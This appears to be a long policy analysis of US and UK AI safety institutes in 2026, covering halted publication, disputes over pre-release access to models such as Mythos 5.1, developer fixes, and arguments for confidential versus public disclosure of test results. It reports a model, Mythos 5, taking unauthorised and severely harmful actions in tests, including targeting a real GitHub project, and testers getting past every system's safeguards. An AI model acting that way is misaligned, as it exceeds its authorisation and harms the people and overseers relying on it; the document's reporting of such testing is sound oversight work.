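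The framework could still leave the government better informed. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what their own testers found. Ordinary tests of a model's replies cannot reveal most of this. If that happens, officials will know more than the institute's testers did in 2024, but the public will learn less than it did then.

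The same briefing identifies several weaknesses: developers can decline to take part, the review may be too short to find a problem, and the threshold may leave out models that matter. Federal computer systems that hold sensitive details about models also become a more attractive target for hackers. Officials therefore have to weigh the security risk of secrecy against the danger of publishing.

### Closer to the White House

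On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report of a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

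According to a senior Commerce official cited in the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, around April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the institute when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. The halt would then look more like a decision by someone Lutnick had put in charge than an attack by a rival office. Much of the control over the institute would also have shifted before the public heard about it.

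In November, the AP described an informal reporting line to a White House office. This arrangement would be particularly hard for Congress or the press to examine, because there may be no order stating who can change or delay a report.

Critics told the AP that political appointees might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others argued that closeness to the President could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument because the institute has a small budget and no permanent director, but more money for testing would not by itself lead to more published results.

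There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. It also isn't clear that the industry wanted a weaker institute, since OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it a week before the reported halt. But a company can want a capable government tester without wanting it to publish unflattering results. The clearest sign of political influence is that the institute kept publishing assessments of Chinese models after it stopped publishing assessments of American ones. This is partly because the Chinese models can be downloaded, while testing the American ones requires confidential access. But that doesn't explain why the institute could publish two full assessments of American models in 2024, when it also depended on voluntary access.

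### No sign of a resumption

The institute seems not to have published any new assessment of an American model by late November 2026. On 24 November, the news section of NIST's page for the institute listed only one assessment, of GLM-5.2. The list is incomplete, since it omitted the later report on Kimi K3, but nothing elsewhere suggests that the institute has returned to its 2024 practice.

Some of the institute's work has reached the public through a company. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published results from a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the institute. Many of the questions concerned knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale kept the questions private so that models would not have seen them before the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran the test on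 about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Although the government chose the subject, Scale published the results. They are not an official assessment of any model, and they do not replace the results that the institute has not published.

In November, the White House responded to the AP's specific questions about the institute with a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had requested from his science and technology advisers. It did not answer the questions, explain why publication had stopped, or say when the institute might start again.

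## What can the institutes do if a developer refuses access or ignores a finding?

An institute without legal powers can lose access to models as easily as it can lose permission to publish. In September 2026 the UK institute did not receive one of the year's most capable models before release, and for several weeks it was unclear whether it would receive the next ones. Developers have responded better to its findings, at least in the cases they have made public.

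### Early disputes over access

The press reported in 2024 that developers had not given the British institute the early access they had promised Rishi Sunak the year before. The institute had tested at least one unreleased model by then, so it had received some early access. In May, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute's first published results covered five models that were already publicly available, so those results did not show whether developers had kept their promise.

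In 2025 there was a dispute over when Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute. Hersey (2025) reported for MLex in September that civil society groups feared Google DeepMind's novel way of releasing models meant it was failing to keep its voluntary commitments. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were still sharing models with government testers in the UK and US, although no rule required it.

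A promise of access before release depends on what counts as a release, and the published terms of the access agreements do not settle this. Suppose a company opens a model to the public as a trial, shares it with an institute a week later and announces the finished version a month after that. The company can say that the institute had the model before release, but a critic can object that the trial was the release.

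### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK institute for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaints of 2024 and 2025. ITPro made the narrower claim that this was the first time Anthropic had withheld one of its models.

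Anthropic gave no public explanation. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and said that Anthropic was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. This wording suggested that a British government body was excluded, but did not confirm it. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the British institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

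The gap mattered because Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions in the institute's tests that July. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these results do not predict real-world behaviour. The British institute had tested Mythos 5 and was well placed to check the improvement, but it did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

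An institute without early access can usually test the finished product like any other customer, but Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale. The UK institute could have asked its American counterpart for results, since the two had agreed in 2024 to share information and access to models. It is not publicly known whether it did. Otherwise it could only appeal to Anthropic or ministers, or tell the public.

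The government did not volunteer the information. In response to the newspaper report, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the House of Commons. Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Neither the spokesperson nor Burnham said whether the institute had the model.

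Later that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. In what is probably the same letter, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

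In January the government refused to give regular updates on which models the institute was testing, but in September it named GPT-6 Astra when it needed a reassuring example. If ministers announce the tests that go ahead and say nothing about those that don't, the public will overestimate the institute's access.

Members of Parliament also had trouble questioning the institute. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee was then investigating AI and the future of work. Byrne's letter does not mention Mythos 5.1, but regular meetings would have given MPs a chance to ask about access before they read about it in a newspaper.

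### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was also among the officials who had reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing.

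The unnamed official gave two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The second is reasonable, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first.

A developer could release a model to the public as soon as the American review ends. The British institute would then get no early access, even though nobody had refused it.

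The official said this had been American policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release weeks earlier. Either American officials had finished reviewing Astra by then, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's formal statement did not confirm the account, but said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

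It is unclear how many models the request affected. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the report as a sign that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models. Neither company answered his questions before he published, and the government did not confirm that any of these three models had gone untested by the institute.

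### Access resumes in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit described this as a reversal of American policy and cited the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan partly credited a recent gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles.

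In his announcement, Narayan said the government had worked "to retain access", without conceding that the institute had lost any. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. The only example Narayan named was a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence about OpenAI came in December, when the institute published its test of a less restricted, non-public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute has published nothing to indicate that it ever received Mythos 5.1.

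The table separates what people said on the record from what rests on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's letter | Yes |
| Only American organisations had the model | Anthropic's announcement and the institute's letter | Yes, but without a reason |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Two unnamed sources and an unnamed British official | No |
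| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico's reading of Anthropic's announcement | No |
| OpenAI withheld a model from the institute | No specific model reported | No |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph's report | Narayan announced access but did not describe the request |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan's speech | Yes |

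Before the reversal, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had argued that any British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The quick reversal counts against his forecast, but Britain regained access by lobbying and might have to lobby again. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

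Other countries have the same problem. Yoo reported in July 2026 that American restrictions on Mythos had worried several national institutes (*US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). At a meeting in Seoul, their delegates asked the United States to share relevant information before taking similar steps.

### What developers have fixed

When the British institute has access to a model and finds a weakness, it tells the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," an institute researcher named Davies told The Star. The newspaper reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's Gemini. That report is one of the few public indications of how a Google model fared in the institute's tests.

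OpenAI and Anthropic described the best-known fixes in September 2025. NIST, the American institute's parent body, confirmed that security had improved at both companies, so the public did not have to rely on the companies' claims alone.

A fix for a safeguard often makes an attack harder without ruling it out. In December 2025, Narayan said in a UK government press release that testing with developers helped find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. But the institute's Trends Report, published with that release, found that testers could still get past every system's safeguards, although it was taking them longer, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Hospitals would benefit from such an improvement, but they would be wrong to assume that a fixed vulnerability was no longer a danger.

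The developers' system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable report the vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but reporting a vulnerability does not show that the developer fixed it before release, or at all.

The 2024 tests of the upgraded Claude come closest to a documented case of a weakness that remained after testing, because a prompt the British testers had developed against the previous model still worked unchanged. They had tested the previous model before its release in June, four months before the upgrade. It isn't publicly known whether they had given Anthropic the prompt, so the company may have tried and failed to fix the weakness, decided not to fix it, or not known about it.

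Anthropic responded more openly to the institute's incident of July 2026. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes analyses that the company and the institute published on 23 October. When Anthropic restarted the test from a point shortly before the misconduct, Mythos 5 repeated it in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The company noted that testers had disabled the safeguards it uses for general release, but it still published a result that made its product look worse, about an incident the public already knew of.

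A harm that appears after release is harder to trace back to a test. In May 2026, according to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. Her remark suggests that testing had failed, but no public record establishes that the institute tested that Grok model before release. The institute may never have had access to the model, it may have missed the problem, or it may have warned xAI and the company did too little.

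### Whether a finding has delayed a release

No developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of an institute's finding. A company could have postponed a launch by a few days to fix a flaw without telling anyone, but the delays and withdrawals that became public in 2026 had other stated or reported causes.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety concerns. Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs in October that the model "didn't refuse enough" and that its alignment had not progressed far enough. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him presenting the decision as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. He did not mention either institute in the quoted remarks.

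The British institute may have influenced Anthropic's decision in November to delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, saying it was to strengthen the model's safety. Prime Minister Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier. On the day of the announcement, Burnham told MPs that the institute believed AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The institute's general warning could therefore have reached Amodei through Burnham, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that a test of a particular model prompted the delay.

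### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The US government twice restricted access to leading American models in June 2026. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because foreign nationals were difficult to separate from other users, the company suspended access for all its customers.

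Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a restricted group two weeks after the order. The Commerce Department then lifted the order on both models less than three weeks after imposing it, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

The British institute had already tested both models, Mythos and Fable. On 16 June a government minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to them before release, and that it had used this access to identify risks. Anthropic released the models after those tests, and there is no sign that the institute had advised against releasing them.

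The American institute belongs to the department that issued the order, but its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. According to Transformer, its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it only days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer attributes the outcome to competition among people who influence the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Lutnick. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to restore access.

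Late that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to two White House offices, one run by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Gold's source said both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

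The executive order signed earlier that month had promised a voluntary review process. OpenAI executives said in a briefing that it did not exist yet, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. So OpenAI held back its model without a written procedure that it or the public could consult.

Transformer describes the American institute as only peripherally involved in delaying and later approving GPT-5.6. The decision-makers may still have learned some of what the institute knew, since Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who headed the two White House offices, to help manage it. But the government has not published the institute's tests of these models, so outsiders cannot compare the findings with the decisions.

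The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that by August Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners that would receive their most capable models. The White House described participation as voluntary.

### Whether influence can replace legal power

The case for relying on influence is that developers usually listen to skilled testers, even when no law requires it. The UK institute has more influence than the US one. Transformer notes that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. A company that ignored a serious warning would risk ministers hearing about it. It would also lose free help from testers who had found problems its own staff missed.

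The fixes support this argument, but they mostly concern findings that a company would want to act on. A developer that repairs a weak safeguard gets a better product and may avoid a scandal. No public case shows what a developer would do if the only adequate response was to postpone a major launch by months while a competitor went ahead. In the hospital example, the developer might accept the institute's one-in-three figure and still decide that the risk was tolerable. The institute could not hold up the release, but it could warn ministers, alert the National Cyber Security Centre or, if its agreement with the developer allowed, publish the figure.

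De Zoete acknowledged to MPs on 13 October that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model it considered dangerous. He said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Asked whether the system was voluntary, Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's top official, confirmed that for the moment it was. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports both answers.

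Developers often decide for themselves what counts as too dangerous. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they applied different thresholds and judged their own compliance. A company can therefore accept that an institute's finding is correct but disagree that it should stop a release.

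At the same hearing, Duff Gordon said that if the institute or Britain's intelligence services warned OpenAI about a dangerous model, the company would investigate at once and could pause deployment or training, or abandon the release. Lord Booth-Smith said that after such a warning Anthropic would withdraw the model if it received convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports both companies' main reservation, that they cannot always switch off a model that another company hosts.

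These are the clearest public assurances that an institute's warning could stop a model, and either company would struggle to justify breaking its word to Parliament. But OpenAI said only what it could do, and Anthropic would presumably decide whether the evidence was convincing. The institute would also need access to the model to produce that evidence. Six weeks before Booth-Smith spoke, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access.

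## Is there a good case for telling an institute and not the public?

Developers, governments and scholars have given four reasons for telling an institute about a risk but not the public: publication may spread dangerous methods, most people would misread raw results, commercial secrets deserve protection, and companies may say more in confidence. Each reason has some force, but a test result contains many facts, and a good reason to withhold one may not apply to another.

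### One finding in six layers

Suppose a developer recruits 60 people with no scientific training to test an unreleased model. Each attempts one difficult step in making a toxin, using a harmless substitute. Of the 30 who can consult the model with its safeguards off, 12 succeed, compared with 3 of the 30 who have only the internet. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter.

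The table divides this finding into layers that the developer could disclose separately. The last column follows *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers. The Forum sorts information from biology tests into three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted networks such as government agencies and selected researchers, and one for the few parties who have to deal with the risk.

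| Layer | In the example | Developers' own guideline |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The developer tested whether the model helps novices in a laboratory | Public |
| Who ran it and with what access | The developer and an institute, with the safeguards off | Type of test public; model's name depends on the result |
| Headline conclusion | The model makes the task much easier for novices | Usually public, at least as a risk level |
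| Developer's response | New training and a filter | Risk level before and after the fix usually public |
| Scores | 12 of 30 with the model, 3 of 30 without | Usually public; detailed analysis for trusted networks |
| Method | The substance, the instructions and the prompts that worked | Outline public; details for trusted networks or fewer |

The guidelines are preliminary and allow evaluators to withhold more when a result is alarming. Even then, the Frontier Model Forum expects that evaluators may publish high-level information such as the overall level of risk. Under the substitution claim, however, the developer could keep all six layers from the public.

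### Publication may spread dangerous methods

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The argument for secrecy adds the premises that attackers can read anything the public can, and that an institute can help repair a flaw without publicising it. If both are true, telling only the institute gets most of the benefit of disclosure with less of the danger.

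Bostrom, a philosopher, leaves the policy question open. Developers draw the practical conclusion in the Forum's guidelines, and the reported American halt on publication in June 2026 came amid similar concerns about misuse. The British AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a further reason to keep its methods secret, which is that people could manipulate its tests if they knew the details.

Three of Bostrom's categories help to sort the layers. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because proof that something is possible may encourage others to try it. Drawing attention to a known danger can also help an attacker choose among many possible methods.

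In the example, the method is plainly hazardous data. An attacker could learn from the scores that the model's help is worth having, but not how to get it. The headline conclusion might draw attention to the model, but it adds little as a general idea, because AISI's Trends Report had already reported publicly that frontier models help untrained people to write workable laboratory instructions. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing that the test took place or who ran it. The developer can also say that it has added a filter without explaining how the filter works.

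Publishing a flaw is less dangerous before release, when outsiders cannot use the model unless they steal it, and after the developer has released a repaired version, when the old result is less useful to an attacker. The difficult case is a model that is already on sale with the flaw unrepaired, because naming the model helps attackers find it but also warns the people most exposed. The Forum's guidelines are inconsistent here. They recommend naming a tested model if it is already public, so that outside experts can help, but they also advise against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable flaw that could greatly increase biological risks.

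The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in hacking. A hospital can update its software within hours of a warning about hacking, but nobody can protect a whole population from a new toxin that fast. The British institute's practice fits this difference. It has published hacking scores for named models, while its Trends Report gave biology results without naming the models.

The main objection is that people who control secrets often misuse them. Bostrom himself writes that policies restricting information have "often served special interests", and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He adds that clumsy suppression can backfire. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, made it a bestseller.

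Supporters of secrecy can reply by limiting what they withhold and for how long. The Forum suggests that information about a vulnerability could circulate more widely after a repair or a fixed period, such as 12 months. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose that a coordinator collect evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and others and pass important reports to defenders. In the toxin example, the coordinator might alert companies that sell the necessary materials. This is a good reason to give an institute the method, and the developer can still publish the headline conclusion.

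### Most readers would misjudge raw results

A test score means little without knowing how the testers obtained it. Government specialists have that knowledge and most citizens don't, so a published score could cause needless panic or misplaced confidence. On this view, it would be better to give the raw results to people who can interpret them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a growing consensus in favour of reporting safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. But the paper also includes independent experts from academia and civil society among those who should receive key information, so its case for expert readers does not support restricting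 the information to a government institute.

The public could misread published test results. A casual reader would conclude from o1's low score on the faulty-tool tasks that it was worse than its predecessor, and could miss the defects in the test version. In the toxin example, a newspaper might report that two in five amateurs can make the toxin with the model's help, even though the participants had completed only one step, with a harmless substitute.

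In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss rejects relying on insiders: "AI doesn't need a priesthood. It needs a prospectus." A prospectus tells investors about a company's finances and risks, and many investors cannot interpret one alone. The Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes how accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on the disclosures that American law had required since the 1930s. Lay readers can rely on such specialists, but the specialists need published data.

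A defender of the expert argument could answer that this took decades, and that AI testing has no comparable standards yet. But the American reporting rules did not begin with standardised reports either, and AISI has already shown it can publish difficult results with an explanation. It told readers of its Zero Energy report to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reported a long list of caveats that would have made the results look less alarming, including that AISI had not installed security updates from September 2026 or later. Not every reader will notice such caveats, but journalists can report them once an institute has written them down.

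Publishing only a summary is also a problem, because its writer may want to give a particular impression. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the increase in the time AISI took to break models' safeguards, from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another, as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, and the press release acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable. But two models cannot establish a general trend, and readers could not have known that the claim rested on two models if AISI had not published the underlying figures.

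The expert argument therefore justifies withholding scores until someone has explained them. It gives no reason to withhold the main conclusion, which is already the experts' interpretation, or to withhold the fact that the developer has changed its safeguards.

### Commercial secrets deserve protection

A developer may spend years on a technique that a competitor could copy from a short description. If testing forced it to reveal such techniques publicly, it would have less reason to develop them or to let outsiders test its models. An institute doesn't sell rival products, so the developer loses little by letting it examine the technique in confidence.

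Developers and governments both accept the case for telling an institute and not the public. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company aims to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It aims to do so where sharing would make frontier AI safer, and with due regard for proprietary information. The quoted passage contains no commitment to inform the public, so it is one of the closest things to the substitution claim that a leading developer has put in writing. The paper gave the company half marks on sharing information with government and industry, because phrases such as "may" and "aim to" commit it to little.

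Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, agrees that the law should protect AI companies' secrets but argues that the category is too broad. Under American law, almost any information can qualify if a company treats it as secret and would lose a competitive advantage if rivals learned it. That can include a testing procedure, a failed research idea, or even the fact that a model has a certain ability. A company can also label something a trade secret because it is embarrassing, and the public cannot tell unless someone can contest the label.

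In the toxin example, the developer could reasonably keep a new testing technique or the design of its filter secret. It would have a weaker case for withholding the main conclusion, that the model helps novices. Bad publicity would reduce sales, but a competitor could not use that conclusion to build a better product. Before release, it might reveal an ability that rivals did not know about, but after release they could test the model themselves.

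Hattingh would therefore prohibit trade-secret redactions that hide information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and would let the state challenge doubtful redactions. He accepts that a safety technique can be both essential to understanding a risk and extremely valuable, which developers might raise as an objection. He would still let companies withhold details on other grounds, such as national security.

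Promises of confidentiality can also outlast the reasons for making them. Hattingh describes *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data that Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency on the understanding that the agency would not publish it. The Supreme Court held that the agency could not break that promise, even under a law that allowed publication to protect health or the environment. The court allowed disclosure of data that Monsanto supplied after the law passed, without such a promise.

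Under the ruling, the American institute may find it legally difficult or expensive to publish a serious finding if it has promised the developer secrecy in its unpublished agreements. The ruling does not apply in Britain, but it gives the American institute a reason to agree on exceptions to secrecy before it accepts a developer's information.

### Developers may say more in confidence

Bank supervision offers the most carefully developed version of this argument. American supervisors examine each bank at least once every 12 or 18 months and rate it from one to five, and the bank may not publish the report without permission. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that this secrecy makes it easier for supervisors to collect information.

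Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain that a supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank, so it depends partly on what the bank chooses to reveal. A bank that reveals a problem has to deal with the supervisor, and if the supervisor publishes the problem, the bank also has to deal with frightened investors. Their reaction does the most damage when the bank is in trouble, so publication discourages candour just when the supervisor most needs it.

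AI institutes depend even more on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic shared details of their safeguards with them in confidence, which helped produce fixes. According to CyberScoop, one vulnerability was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch the flaw. Although the tests were confidential, the companies described this work publicly afterwards.

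Fear of publicity can also stop a company from looking for a problem. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* describes how companies can influence which research takes place and who sees the results. Its policy options include limiting confidentiality protections and expanding the legal privileges that protect some information from disclosure. That combination makes sense if secrecy can encourage honest investigation in some cases and hide the results in others.

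Critics of bank secrecy argue that it also protects supervisors from scrutiny. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that outsiders struggle to judge whether examinations are timely and robust. One example is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. If its investments and uninsured deposits had been disclosed earlier, outsiders might have raised alarms about risks that regulators were not recognising, according to the same blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024).

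Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge that supervisors have their own incentives and that publicity can make them act sooner. They suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. That would preserve confidentiality during the examination, but the audit would come too late to help anyone the failure had harmed.

They also make an exception for tests meant to restore confidence, which cannot be done in secret. The US government published the results of its "stress tests" on the 19 largest banks in 2009 for this reason. The British government gives public trust as one reason for publishing AI test results. To the extent that this is the purpose of testing, the candour argument does not apply.

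Whether confidentiality benefits the public depends partly on how much an institute passes on. Suppose a developer knows ten equally important facts about a model and would publish five of them, but would tell an institute nine in confidence. The public learns more through the institute only if the institute passes on at least six of the nine.

Even that assumes the developer stays equally candid. If it learns that the institute publishes six facts out of nine, it may reveal only seven next time, and the institute would have to publish six of those seven to tell the public as much as before. The unpublished facts may also be the most important, since a company has most reason to hide its worst results. Their importance makes the institute's information more valuable, but also gives the developer more reason to insist on secrecy.

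No outsider knows the real share. By May 2026 the American institute had published fewer than one in five of its evaluations, but that fraction cannot be compared directly with the 56%, because each evaluation contains many facts.

Unpublished facts have some value too, because an institute can use them to help a developer repair a flaw, improve its own tests or warn other parts of government. If an unpublished fact is worth a quarter as much as a published one, the institute needs to publish only four of the nine, because those four plus a quarter each for the other five come to 5.25. If an unpublished fact is worth half as much, publishing two is enough.

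But the developer can do better than either choice in this comparison by publishing the five facts it was willing to publish and telling the institute the other four in confidence. Counting those four at a quarter each, the total is six, even if the institute never publishes anything. The candour argument is a reason to tell an institute in confidence what a developer would otherwise hide, but not a reason to stop publishing the rest. A developer might object that an institute that knows all the facts could contradict the developer's public account, but that is also one of the main benefits of having the institute.

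In a 2024 letter quoted by Computer Weekly, current and former employees of AI companies defended a similar order of disclosure. They accepted that they should raise concerns confidentially first, once there was an anonymous process for reporting them to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Until then, they wanted to remain free to tell the public.

### When "tested by government" sounds like "safe"

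The four arguments give almost no reason to withhold the first two layers of the toxin finding. A developer can nearly always say that a test took place and who ran it. But these layers are also the most likely to mislead if published alone. A customer who reads that a government institute tested the model may assume that it passed, even though the test found that novices succeeded four times as often with the model's help.

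The institutes have tried to prevent this with warnings like those in their 2024 reports. The AI Safety Institute did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers. AISI has also written that the science is too immature for independent tests to count as certification.

Companies and officials mention tests without giving their results. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both institutes among the organisations that have tested its models. The passage gives no findings, although some appear in the company's system cards. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office mentioned the test of GPT-6 Astra but not its results. Its spokesperson told ITPro that AISI worked with companies "to make models safer". That did not amount to calling Astra safe, but it gave no hint of what AISI later reported about the model's unauthorised attacks.

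The reassurance can mislead even when a test went well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. A small change to a product can undo its safety features, and a test of the underlying model reveals little about an app that another company builds on it.

Governments could avoid this misunderstanding by keeping even the fact of a test secret, and they sometimes do. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the October 2026 announcement did not specify all the models under evaluation. But officials can still disclose a test when it suits them, as they did with Astra. A better remedy is Bostrom's suggestion that when partial information is dangerous, the best response may be to provide more of it.

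The candour calculation also depends on how much harm false reassurance does, which the table's columns measure in units of published facts. The table shows how many of the nine facts the institute would have to publish for the public to be better off than with the developer's five.

| Value of a fact the institute keeps | No harm | Harm equal to one fact | Harm equal to two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
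| Nothing | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| A quarter of a published fact | 4 | 6 | 7 |
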